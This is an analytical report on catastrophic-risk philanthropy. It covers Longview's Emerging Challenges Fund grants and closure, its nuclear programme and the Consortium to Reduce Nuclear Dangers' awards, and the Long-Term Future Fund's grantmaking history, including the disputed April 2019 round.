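| Aug 2023 | Carnegie Endowment: study of how a nuclear conflict could escalate | Nuclear | $52,000 |
| Dec 2023 | FAR.AI: weaknesses in advanced AI systems | AI | $100,000 |
| Dec 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity: germ-killing far-UVC light | Biosecurity | $50,000 |
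| Dec 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute: bias in nuclear decisions | Nuclear | $20,000 |
| 2024 | Six European civil society groups: work on the EU AI Act | AI | $733,000 |
| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks: non-nuclear deterrence | Nuclear | $210,000 |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service: technical experts in government | Mixed | $150,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience: policy advice on biosecurity and AI | Mixed | $150,000 |
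| 2024 | Pacific Forum: US-China Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials | Mixed | $50,000 |

The disease centre's grant shows how a small fund can fill gaps left by larger funders. The US government and large foundations paid for most of the centre's work but generally restricted their money to research itself. The centre needed a director of research and administration, and reported that it would struggle to find funding for the post. Longview judged that a good administrator would make all of the centre's researchers more productive.

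ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for certain dangerous abilities before their release. In August 2023 it still needed millions of dollars for the following 18 months. The fund's $220,000 grant, its largest up to then, covered only a fraction of that need. Because such a project is easy to explain and clearly relevant, other funders were likely to notice it too.

Longview Philanthropy later briefly summarized the results of the eight 2023 grants. Carnegie's project "revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain", a modest and believable result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", which is a large effect to attribute to $100,000 and a workshop, even if the workshop's ideas did reach the treaty's negotiators. None of the eight entries describes a disappointment, although hits-based giving would be expected to produce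 several. The summary therefore probably records what grantees did more than whether the grants were worth making.

### From three causes to mostly AI

In its first round, the fund deliberately spread its money across causes because even experts could not say which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. Giving What We Can wrote that this approach might change if one cause became persistently more cost-effective. Adding up the grants gives these shares.

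| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear | Mixed or general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 34% | 9% | 17% | $175,000 |
| 2023 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 0% | $732,000 |
| 2024 | 57% | 0% | 16% | 27% | $1,293,000 |

AI's share looks flat from 2023 to 2024 only because of the mixed grants. If they all count as AI, its 2024 share was 84%. Biosecurity lost the most, going from $230,000 in 2023 to no grant of its own in 2024. Even if the Horizon and Long-Term Resilience grants both count entirely as biosecurity, its share fell to 23%.

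Longview has not published amounts for the six 2025 grants in its public appeal, but it has described their purposes. Some grantees worked on American and European rules for the most advanced AI, partly by training people for government jobs, and on talks between the United States and China about AI and arms control. Others tested what AI systems can do, studied whether AI could make biological attacks easier, or looked at AI's wider effects on society. All of these purposes involve AI, and by 2025 the fund seems to have addressed biological and nuclear risks mainly where AI made them worse.

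The earlier grants add up to $2.2 million and the fund's final total exceeds $3.5 million, so Longview must have granted at least $1.3 million after 2024. Spread over six grants, that would be more than $200,000 each, about five times the first-round average.

### Why six European groups needed many donors

More than half of the fund's 2024 money went to six civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The code sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the act. The drafting needed skilled staff and could not wait, so the fund gave the groups $733,000, an average of about $122,000 each.

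Longview gave three reasons for using this fund: expert help with the code was important and easy to explain, the fund could pay quickly, and the groups had to "remain credibly independent from any single interest group". Companies that disliked a strict draft could have attacked groups that depended on one rich backer.

The groups' independence was partial. No single donor paid for the work, but one team chose all six groups, and Open Philanthropy paid much of that team's running costs, which a determined lobbyist could have used to question their independence. Still, these grants are the strongest argument in the fund's record for its existence, because in this case having many donors was itself useful to the grantees.

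### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Townsend's evaluation, published in the month of the renaming, was partly a response to demand from other fundraisers. Giving What We Can surveyed 16 fundraising organisations and asked which evaluator they did not yet rely on but might if it received a good review. Six named Longview, more than any other evaluator except the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing.

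Townsend had partial access to the private reasoning on all of the fund's grants, and almost full access for several. But he decided that these grants alone were not enough to reach a conclusion, because many went to projects that Open Philanthropy or one of Longview's clients would otherwise have funded. So he also looked at Longview's grants outside the fund, and at whether Longview coordinated well with other funders.

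He found encouraging but indirect evidence of coordination. The documents referred to cases where Longview and another funder had set their grants together or shared their reasoning, but he did not check any of these in detail. This is a significant gap, because the claim that displacement is harmless depends on the freed money being put to good use.

Townsend then compared the fund with the Long-Term Future Fund, the only other one in the field that he had evaluated.

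| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recipient | Larger organisations | Individuals and small new projects |
| Number and size of grants | Few and larger | Many and small |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Share going to AI | Lower | Higher |
| Defined bar for funding | No | Yes |
| Chance of displacing another funder | Higher | Lower |
| Public reasoning | Fuller, but one-sided | Briefer, but more balanced |

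He thought Longview's process had less room for improvement, but he did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. A careful process that picks projects someone else would have funded could easily do less good than a rougher one that picks projects nobody else would fund. Because there was so little anyone could measure, he found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund. He recommended both and planned to give each half of the money in Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund.

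Some limits of the evaluation apply especially to this comparison. Townsend noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm, so two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same grant. He concluded that there was no clearly better alternative before he had looked at the Founders Pledge fund. He had also helped announce the Longtermism Fund and defend it against critics 15 months earlier. He prominently disclosed Giving What We Can's conflict of interest, and there is no sign that it biased his conclusions, but a reviewer who had no part in the launch might have questioned more closely whether the fund was needed.

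### About $690 a donor

The good verdict attracted donations. In November 2025 Longview reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million that year, an average of about $690. Part of this money came through another pooled fund, Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, which lists transfers of about $422,000, £105,000 and €32,000 from March to October 2025. These total roughly $600,000, or about 40% of the $1.5 million.

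The average is therefore less reliable than it looks. If Longview counted the Risks and Resilience Fund as one donor, the others gave an average of about $415 each. According to the closing notice, "more than 2,000" donors have given since 2022. If 2,171 people gave in 2025 alone, the four-year total should be well above that, so the figure of 2,171 may already cover all the years. In that case, fewer people gave in 2025 and the average gift was larger. Either way, these were ordinary donors giving hundreds of dollars, or perhaps a thousand or two.

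The fund accounted for about 3% of the money Longview had directed in 2025 by the time of the appeal. The whole $1.5 million would have paid for between two and three average grants from Longview's private Frontier AI Fund.

Longview directed about $2 million per employee in 2025, based on Manifund's late-2026 count of Longview's staff. The real figure was probably higher because the staff was smaller in 2025. At that rate, the public fund matched the rest of Longview in money directed per employee only if it took less than about nine months of one person's time that year. That may have been possible because the grants came out of research that Longview was doing anyway, but someone also had to write public reports, answer donors and compare projects across three fields. The estimate is crude because staff who spent less time on the fund would not necessarily have brought in large gifts at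 the average rate.

The value a small donor got from a gift depended on how much they trusted the larger funders. Suppose half of a $690 gift replaced money another funder would have given, and the donor thought that funder's next project was 20% less valuable. The donor would lose 20% of $345, or $69, which seems a reasonable price for expert selection. A donor who cared only about nuclear war might have discounted the next project by 90% and lost about $310.

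### The closure

In its closing notice, Longview said that running a public fund across several causes takes "sustained time and attention", and that its comparative advantage lies in advising major donors. On an earlier version of the fund's page, copied by Granted AI, Longview had already told the small donors it was asking for money that most of its impact came from helping major donors give.

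Longview's staffing is further evidence of this. It had no biosecurity programme, so it needed expertise from elsewhere to run a fund that was also meant to cover biosecurity. The closing notice appears beside a list of four fund managers. Two are nuclear specialists and one works on AI, although the grants had shifted almost entirely to AI. Longview could have narrowed the fund to match its staff, but an AI-only version would have competed with its own Frontier AI Fund for the same grantmakers.

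However, some of what the fund provided is hard to replace. Longview's private funds cannot give a grantee thousands of small supporters, and the six European groups needed something close to that. The fund's reports were also the public's only regular account of why Longview backed particular projects. A person with $690 and no firm view about which catastrophe is most likely could leave the choice among AI, pandemics and nuclear war to people who study all three, which the new Transformative AI Fund's narrower remit does not allow.

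The loss is partial because Giving What We Can's website still lists the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers several causes, and Longview's own Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. The closure also takes no funding from a project if Longview's clients or Coefficient would have paid for it anyway.

On these figures Longview was probably right to close the fund. Its staff can move far more money elsewhere, and the fund had attracted perhaps a fiftieth as many donors as GiveWell had when the founders made their comparison. The stronger criticism is that Longview did not hand the fund to someone who could have made running a $1.5 million-a-year fund their main job. In its notice, Longview directed donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth and which had been passing money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Donations that reached Giving What We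 Can by September 30, 2026 go into the last grant round, and Longview planned to publish a final report before the end of the year.

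## Longview's nuclear and biosecurity grants

Longview's public fund covered AI, pandemics and nuclear war. After it closed, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was Longview's main fund for causes other than AI. Nuclear policy receives far less money than AI safety, and a gift there is less likely to replace money Coefficient would have given. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $500,000 in April 2022 to support this work, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. But Open Philanthropy's own focus areas for catastrophic risks were AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building the field's capacity, with no programme for nuclear weapons.

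### What the MacArthur Foundation left behind

The MacArthur Foundation funded nuclear security for more than three decades. Its *Nuclear Challenges* puts its giving at $460 million before a $100 million push between 2015 and 2020. That push aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs, and to eliminate existing stocks. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a last set of grants, worth about $30 million and running until 2023. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw good evidence of grantees' influence on policy but no longer saw a path to the foundation's goal.

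Estimates of how much funding the field lost vary widely. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, the 2022 post that announced Longview's entry, cited two of them. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a foundation network where she had worked. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives a figure for the field's funding today.

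| Estimate | Field's total per year | MacArthur's part |
|---|---|---|
| Longview's 2022 post, for 2018 | $51.9M | 54%, about $28M |
| Longview's 2022 post, second source | $81M | 45%, about $36M |
| Toma, 2022 | $47M | about $15M |
| Longview, 2026 | $45M | none |

If the last two rows are comparable, other donors have replaced nearly all of MacArthur's money, although inflation means that $45 million buys less than it did. If the $81 million figure is right, the field has shrunk by almost half. Part of the disagreement probably comes from large multi-year grants, which can make funding look high in one year and low in the next. Figures quoted in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, range from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, and donors have reason to doubt any single figure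 for it.

Evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months for the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Ten of the field's core organisations had received flexible money to help them through the transition. Nearly half had found some replacement funding, but most still worried about keeping up their usual work. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave.

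Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because she assumed that Longview would give around $10 million a year. Longview had said only that its new programme might make grants "totalling up to $10 million initially". In a December 2022 note, it withdrew that figure and said that the amount would depend on finding new funders. It gave no reason, but FTX, whose Future Fund had been a major supporter of Longview, had collapsed the month before. Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's method gives a shortfall of $15 million a year.

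These sums are small beside government spending. The US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on arms control, safeguards and other civilian work to reduce nuclear risk, so MacArthur's $15 million was less than 1% of the combined total. Longview argues that private money pays for things governments cannot or will not do, such as unofficial talks with a rival state when official ones have stopped. This seems right for the talks and for research that criticises official policy, but the argument is weaker for technical studies that a government laboratory could do.

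Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommended Longview's fund to donors. In *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, he pointed out that nuclear risk gets less philanthropic attention than AI safety, so a smaller donor could specialise in it and make a difference. Manifund's forecast for 2026 puts AI safety funding at about 40 times the $45 million that Longview counts for nuclear work.

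### Carl Robichaud's programme

Longview began to consider nuclear grants in December 2021, prompted by MacArthur's departure. It hired Carl Robichaud, who until August 2021 had run the field's second-largest grant programme, at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Robichaud began as a contractor and was due to join full-time in September 2022. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 was spread over two years, which would not have funded many grants, so it was probably meant mostly for his time and expenses.

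Before the new team was in place, Longview made its first nuclear grant, $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research organisation. Most of the money was for developing and promoting choices about weapons and their deployment that would make a conventional war less likely to turn nuclear. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship for newcomers and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons in ways that more experts would accept. Longview liked the organisation's concrete proposals and its contacts in the American security establishment. Longview had told applicants for the job working alongside Robichaud that a strong understanding of longtermism would be crucial.

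The longtermist case for funding nuclear work is less obvious than the case for funding AI work, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Toma reports Robichaud's argument that nuclear war could make other existential risks worse even if it did not cause extinction. After a first nuclear war, frightened governments might accept mass surveillance, rely on AI systems they do not understand, or turn to biological weapons.

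Matthew Gentzel, who previously worked on policy research at OpenAI and as an analyst at the US Department of Defense, now manages the fund with Robichaud. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the fund supports applied research, dialogues and training for people who may later hold government posts. The dialogues include Track II talks between outside experts and "Track 1.5" talks, which serving officials also join. The research is meant to produce proposals that officials can take up when a political opportunity arises. The programme has four full-time grantmakers and has made more than 50 grants, but Longview does not publish their total value.

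The nuclear programme concentrates on war between the United States, Russia and China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, with no negotiations on a successor under way. Longview estimates that China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year. These three countries could fight the largest possible war, so a funder who cares most about the worst outcomes has good reason to start with them.

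The drawback of focusing on three great powers is that a smaller war may be more likely. Toma cites a 2019 study which projected that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the earth's surface by 2 to 5°C, with the climate taking more than ten years to recover. Other models project much less cooling. If the 2019 study is close to right, a regional war could threaten billions of people with hunger, and the programme may give that risk too little attention.

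Longview also tries to bring new donors into the field. In 2025 it organised a summit for Giving Pledge signatories and their peers. This was probably the Nuclear Weapons Philanthropy Summit of October 29, which is listed in the events calendar of the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of Ploughshares, a long-standing funder of work against nuclear weapons. Longview has not said how much the guests gave afterwards, so it is unclear whether the event worked.

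### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

In April 2025, Longview joined a nuclear funding consortium with Carnegie Corporation of New York, Robichaud's former employer. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The other initial funders were Longview, Founders Pledge, an anonymous donor and PAX sapiens, a foundation whose Open Nuclear Network studies nuclear risks using public information.

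Sources differ on who founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names only Founders Pledge, Longview and PAX sapiens as founding members. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) and the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* also include Carnegie. Carnegie organised the group and was its largest declared funder at the start, so it was a founder in the ordinary sense. Its statement may have listed only the partners it had recruited.

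The consortium's members search for projects together but make their own grants. Founders Pledge describes them as pooling resources, but the consortium is not a pooled fund of the kind Longview runs. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* explains that Carnegie coordinates while each funder keeps full control of its reviews and grant decisions. Applicants fill in one form, and all the members assess the short proposals. They invite the best applicants to submit a full proposal, which outside experts may also review. One or more members can then fund the project, each under its own grant agreement and without needing the others' consent.

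This arrangement solves part of the giver's dilemma. Two members who would each have funded an entire $600,000 project can agree to give $300,000 each and spend what they save on another project. It also protects unusual ideas better than a committee vote would, because a proposal that only one member likes can still get funded.

The first call opened in June 2025, for grants of $50,000 to $750,000. Carnegie counted nearly 500 applications, while the Global Challenges Foundation says there were more than 500. In January 2026 the members chose 12, totaling $5.44 million.

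| Recipient | Subject | Award | Members paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Tools for deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 | Carnegie, Longview |
| New America | Whether deterrence can recover after it fails | $650,000 | Carnegie, Longview |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Verifying the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 | Carnegie, Longview |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 | Carnegie, Longview, PAX sapiens |
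| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 | Carnegie, Longview |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear programme | $473,500 | Carnegie, Longview |
| Search for Common Ground | Modelling how to reduce nuclear dangers | $450,000 | Carnegie |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 | Carnegie, Founders Pledge |
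| Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | Reducing uncertainty between the US and China | $385,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens |
| Center for a New American Security | Deterring Russia during a war elsewhere | $317,500 | Longview, PAX sapiens |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Common ground between China and the West | $190,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens |

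Longview helped fund ten of the 12 grants, more than any other named member, though Carnegie has not published how much each member paid. Unnamed "other funders" contributed to the same ten projects but not the remaining two. They may be donors who follow Longview's advice, or the anonymous founding donor may work closely with Longview.

About one applicant in 40 succeeded. Longview says the call produced over $68 million in promising proposals, so the members funded about 8% of that amount. If the members judged the proposals fairly, the field can absorb far more money than it gets. However, they were also trying to raise money for the next round, and "promising" is a lower standard than "worth funding".

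Most of the winners were established think tanks and universities. Longview had already supported the Council on Strategic Risks at least three times, with its first nuclear grant and two grants from the public fund. Organizations the funders already knew may have written the best proposals, but a small group of funders can also keep returning to people they know. No award was under $190,000, although applicants could ask for as little as $50,000.

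### Three of the funded projects

A $600,000 grant to MIT pays for a study of whether it is possible to check that states are obeying the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no way to inspect a satellite. The question has become urgent because, according to Longview, Russia is testing space-based nuclear weapons. A detector on another satellite might in principle pick up the radiation that uranium and plutonium give off. But the signal falls with the square of the distance, so a detector 10 kilometres away receives a hundredth of what it would at one kilometre, and space already contains a great deal of natural radiation. A negative answer would also be useful, because diplomats would know to avoid a treaty that relies on inspection from outside.

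The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources, which can include satellite pictures, scientific papers and trade records. China says little about its arsenal, and planners who lack good information tend to assume the worst. A careful public estimate could calm them if it were lower than they feared, but a higher one could strengthen the case for building more American warheads. The members evidently recognised this problem, because their second call for proposals required applicants for such work to explain why greater transparency would reduce nuclear risk rather than increase it. VERTIC's project is valuable mainly if the truth is less alarming than the guesses, or if China would prefer to negotiate once others know what it has.

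Inter Mediate, whose staff include former diplomats and senior United Nations officials, received $440,000 for a nuclear project, about $40,000 of it from Founders Pledge and the rest from Carnegie. The project brings together nuclear experts from linked pairs of countries, from a group that includes the United States, China, North Korea, India and Pakistan. India arms partly against China, and Pakistan arms against India, so talks between India and Pakistan alone can stall over weapons that India says it needs for China. By working on several pairs at once, Inter Mediate hopes that progress with one will make progress with the next easier. Longview did not contribute, which is consistent with its focus on the United States, Russia and China, though it may have had other reasons.

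### The second call

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with global risks, joined the consortium in January 2026, in time to help fund a second round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) offered small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and large ones of up to $1 million over up to three years. The small grants were new and were partly for early-career applicants, who had little chance against the large institutions in the first round. The deadline was May 29, and Carnegie expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter. In late November, Longview's page on the fund listed no second-round awards.

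If the first round's awards all came out of the original $10.2 million, about $4.8 million remains for the second round, plus whatever the Global Challenges Foundation and other new members add. The $10.2 million comes to $5.1 million a year over two years, about a third of what Toma thought MacArthur used to give. Only part of the money is new to the field, because Carnegie was already a large nuclear funder.

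### Whether talks and policy papers reduce the risk

MacArthur's reason for leaving the nuclear field is also relevant to Longview. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, which MacArthur commissioned, examined 228 grants worth $100.8 million. It classified progress as "palliative" if it slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if it kept the situation from getting worse, and "transformative" if it improved the situation. It credited grantees with keeping communication open between hostile governments, which it classified as palliative. It found little evidence of transformative change, and could not link the research and dialogues to the number of nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed countries.

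The evaluation is the best available evidence for the sceptical view, since few programmes of this kind have been so well funded and so closely studied. It also covered the methods that Longview favours, unofficial talks and policy research. MacArthur's own summary says that grantees had "a significant impact" on nuclear risk. The evaluation supports a more modest claim, that they had some effect on a few policies, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and plans for Japan's surplus plutonium.

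One reply from funders is that MacArthur chose an unusually demanding target. It wanted a stable system of nuclear treaties by 2025 and an agreement on weapons materials by 2030, but during the programme the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty on medium-range missiles. Grantees could not have stopped that, and ORS Impact acknowledged that private groups have a limited role when governments are unwilling. The reply is fair, but it implies that these grants work best when relations between governments are already improving, which is not the case now.

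Longview points instead to past successes. The Pugwash Conferences, which used philanthropic money to bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, helped shape the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Philanthropists also funded early work on what became the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after 1991. Longview calls this "a proven model". That is too strong, because it picked the successes in hindsight and did not count the conferences and papers that had no effect. The examples do show that large successes are possible, and hits-based giving needs only a few.

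Toma adds that policy influence is hard to detect. Politicians rarely admit that a campaign or report changed their vote, and several countries must usually act together before anything changes. A lack of measured effects is therefore weaker evidence of failure in this field than in one like vaccination.

Longview warns that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people immediately. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the 12 projects funded by the first round's $5.44 million would have to save 1,088 lives in expectation. If a nuclear war would kill 300 million people, they would together have to cut its probability by less than four in a million. That seems achievable for a dozen competent projects, even without counting future generations. But nobody could observe a change that small, so a badly judged project could raise the probability by the same amount without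 anyone noticing. This rough calculation is therefore a good reason to fund the field, but it gives almost no help in choosing between projects.

In response, the consortium requires applicants to name the officials or institutions they hope to influence and the decisions they expect to change. Its members do not usually prioritize meetings that fail to specify a measurable result. This should screen out conferences whose main purpose is to keep a series going. However, the rule is in tension with one of the funders' own arguments for dialogue. Founders Pledge values unofficial talks partly because they keep communication going in a crisis, and for years the only measurable result of such talks may be whether people still attend. Applying the rule strictly could exclude good dialogues or push applicants to promise results they cannot deliver.

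Donors need different tests for different kinds of work. A feasibility study like MIT's can be judged on its answer, and a fellowship on whether its alumni reach government posts. A dialogue is more like insurance against a crisis, so the useful questions are whether its participants have access to decision-makers and would contact each other if a crisis came.

### Biosecurity without a programme

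Longview Philanthropy still presents biosecurity as one of its three grantmaking areas, alongside AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that thousands of people could already make dangerous pathogens, and that advances in biotechnology will give many more the ability. If 10,000 people are capable of a biological attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 1%. If 100,000 people are capable and each is just as likely to try, the chance rises to nearly 10%.

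Both inputs in that example are invented, and the real values are unknown. Making a pathogen is also only one step towards a pandemic, since an attacker would need one that spreads well and the skill to release it. The argument still broadly holds, because if a fixed fraction of people are malicious, the danger grows as more people become able to make pathogens. The case for defences that help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

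Longview's record in this area is modest. Its public fund made four biosecurity grants totalling $290,000 in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, paid for Longview's two events on far-UVC light, though it already had its own specialists in the subject. Using its money for these events was close to the opposite of bringing new donors into a neglected field.

Longview no longer has staff or a fund devoted to biosecurity. All the grantmakers it counted in late 2025 worked on AI or nuclear weapons, as did all those on its staff list a year later. One research and content manager covers biosecurity along with AI governance and nuclear policy. Longview can still recommend individual biosecurity grants, especially where AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but it no longer has a team dedicated to comparing biosecurity projects.

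One defence of this choice is that Coefficient is already expanding its biosecurity grants quickly, so Longview would add little. But that argument applies even more strongly to AI, where Coefficient spends several times as much and Longview has its largest team. Longview's staffing therefore probably depends as much on its donors' interests and the expertise it has been able to hire as on gaps in funding. A donor whose main concern is pandemics would do better to start with Coefficient, which has biosecurity specialists and now accepts money from other donors.

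## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants than the nuclear consortium did, many of them to individuals. It paid a doctoral student to teach less and do more research, and a man to make YouTube videos about AI. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

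### How the managers chose grants

Anyone could apply to the fund, at first in rounds, of which there were three a year by 2020. Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, became chair in February 2021 and later let people apply at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal credits this change with bringing in projects that other funders missed because of those funders' deadlines or narrower interests.

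By design, most managers had other jobs in the field, such as AI safety research or running an organisation, and worked on the fund three to ten hours a week. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, argues in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work they pay for, and so rarely know enough to back a good idea that others overlook.

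The drawback was that managers had little time for each application. In September 2023, during a public Q&A opened by fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch on the EA Forum), a colleague said the fund ran on about 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 2,000 hours per full-time year, the managers would have had 3,000 hours for the roughly 830 applications received in 2022, or less than four hours each.

Two or three managers usually rated each application, and more did if it was expensive or a close call. The fund paid for projects that scored above a bar, which the managers moved as the fund's income changed. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, they raised the bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

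Following the reasoning of hits-based giving, managers who disagreed leaned towards funding a project that one of them loved and the others felt neutral about. If three managers had scored one proposal 9, 5 and 5 out of ten and all given another 6.5, the fund would have tended to prefer the first, despite its lower average.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for $99,330 from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other tools for people interested in AI safety. The fund manager who investigated strongly supported the grant. Two others thought that the group was spreading itself too thin and that weak websites might put newcomers off the field. The managers voted to approve the grant.

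Individuals applying for living costs could expect about 70% of what they would have earned in industry. Oliver Habryka, a manager who favoured this rule, wanted pay high enough to keep talented people from leaving for industry but low enough to discourage people seeking easy money with little supervision. After the fund published its 2023 report, a commenter found it hard to reconcile $100,000 for one person's six months of AI safety work with the 50,000 patients in rural Uganda whom a health organisation could treat for the same sum. A lower salary would have narrowed that gap only slightly, and a donor who doubts that such research makes disaster less likely has no reason to prefer it to health care at either salary.

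### The April 2019 round

Nick Beckstead ran the fund's first two rounds. He gave mostly to established organisations and published little about his reasons. A new team took over in 2018, and its April 2019 round attracted more attention than any before it. After the managers had taken applications for about a month, the fund unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, and they reopened applications for two more weeks. About 100 people applied.

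The managers first scored the applications and added up the votes. Some felt that this favoured proposals that everyone thought vaguely good and nobody was excited about. The managers then tried another method. Each proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion unless a colleague objected, and how to spend a further 45%. The group worked through the 45% proposals until the money ran out. The second method produced almost the same list, with one grant added and one dropped.

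They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the legal grantmaker, paid 21 of them. The table groups those 21 by subject, using the list in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, strategy and governance | 12 | $381,900 | 44% |
| Training in reasoning, and community projects | 4 | $250,000 | 29% |
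| Forecasting | 3 | $167,000 | 19% |
| Psychology of effective altruism and longtermism | 1 | $50,000 | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 1 | $26,250 | 3% |
| Total | 21 | $875,150 | |

The managers published reasons for every grant, and Habryka's were unusually frank. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student looking for ways to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings. With such a measure, designers might build a system that makes a few thousand paperclips and then stops. Habryka thought this research very unlikely to solve the main problems. He supported Turner anyway because researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and because Turner had taught himself the mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new ideas.

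Other managers explained less. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave much the same reasons for all of them, that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Zhu disclosed that he had founded a software company with one of the three. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, would judge the quality of the grantees' work. The institute received $50,000 in the same round.

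The largest grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Habryka had serious worries about the center, including that some of its best staff had left and that those who remained seemed to have lost interest in the introductory workshops he valued most. He still thought its past impact easily justified its cost, and wanted to keep it stable while he learned more. When a commenter asked why he had not attached conditions, he replied that conditions give an organisation a reason to do the minimum and hide its problems. He also disclosed that he was technically a center employee, because it handled operations for LessWrong, the discussion forum he ran.

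### The disputed grants and the managers' answers

Habryka also posted the reasoning on the EA Forum, where it drew more than 180 comments. Many people praised the openness. The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, wanted to give them as prizes to about 650 young people at two international mathematics competitions, at about $43 a copy.

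Habryka argued that the book teaches scientific and quantitative thinking, and that gifted teenagers can still use these lessons when choosing a university and a career. He called the team the weakest part of the case because he did not know Yagudin. One commenter replied that no evidence supported the grant. The commenter wrote that winners of mathematics competitions already reason well, that books explaining effective altruism directly are much cheaper, and that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer is free online.

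Habryka and others replied that nobody should be trying to recruit competition winners into a movement. They wanted the students to think more clearly and to think about the long term, and doubted that the suggested books would help as much. Yagudin added that the organisers had read the novel, and that he did not think they could have given out the other books as prizes.

These replies explain the choice of book, but whether it was worth $28,000 depends on how many readers later did valuable work on existential risk because of it, which nobody knew. If one of the 650 did, the fund would have paid $28,000 for a whole career, less than it gave Turner for a few months. If none did, it would have bought 650 novels without leading anyone to do such work. The managers could have estimated the effect by giving out the books at only one of the two competitions, then asking both groups a few years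 later what they were doing.

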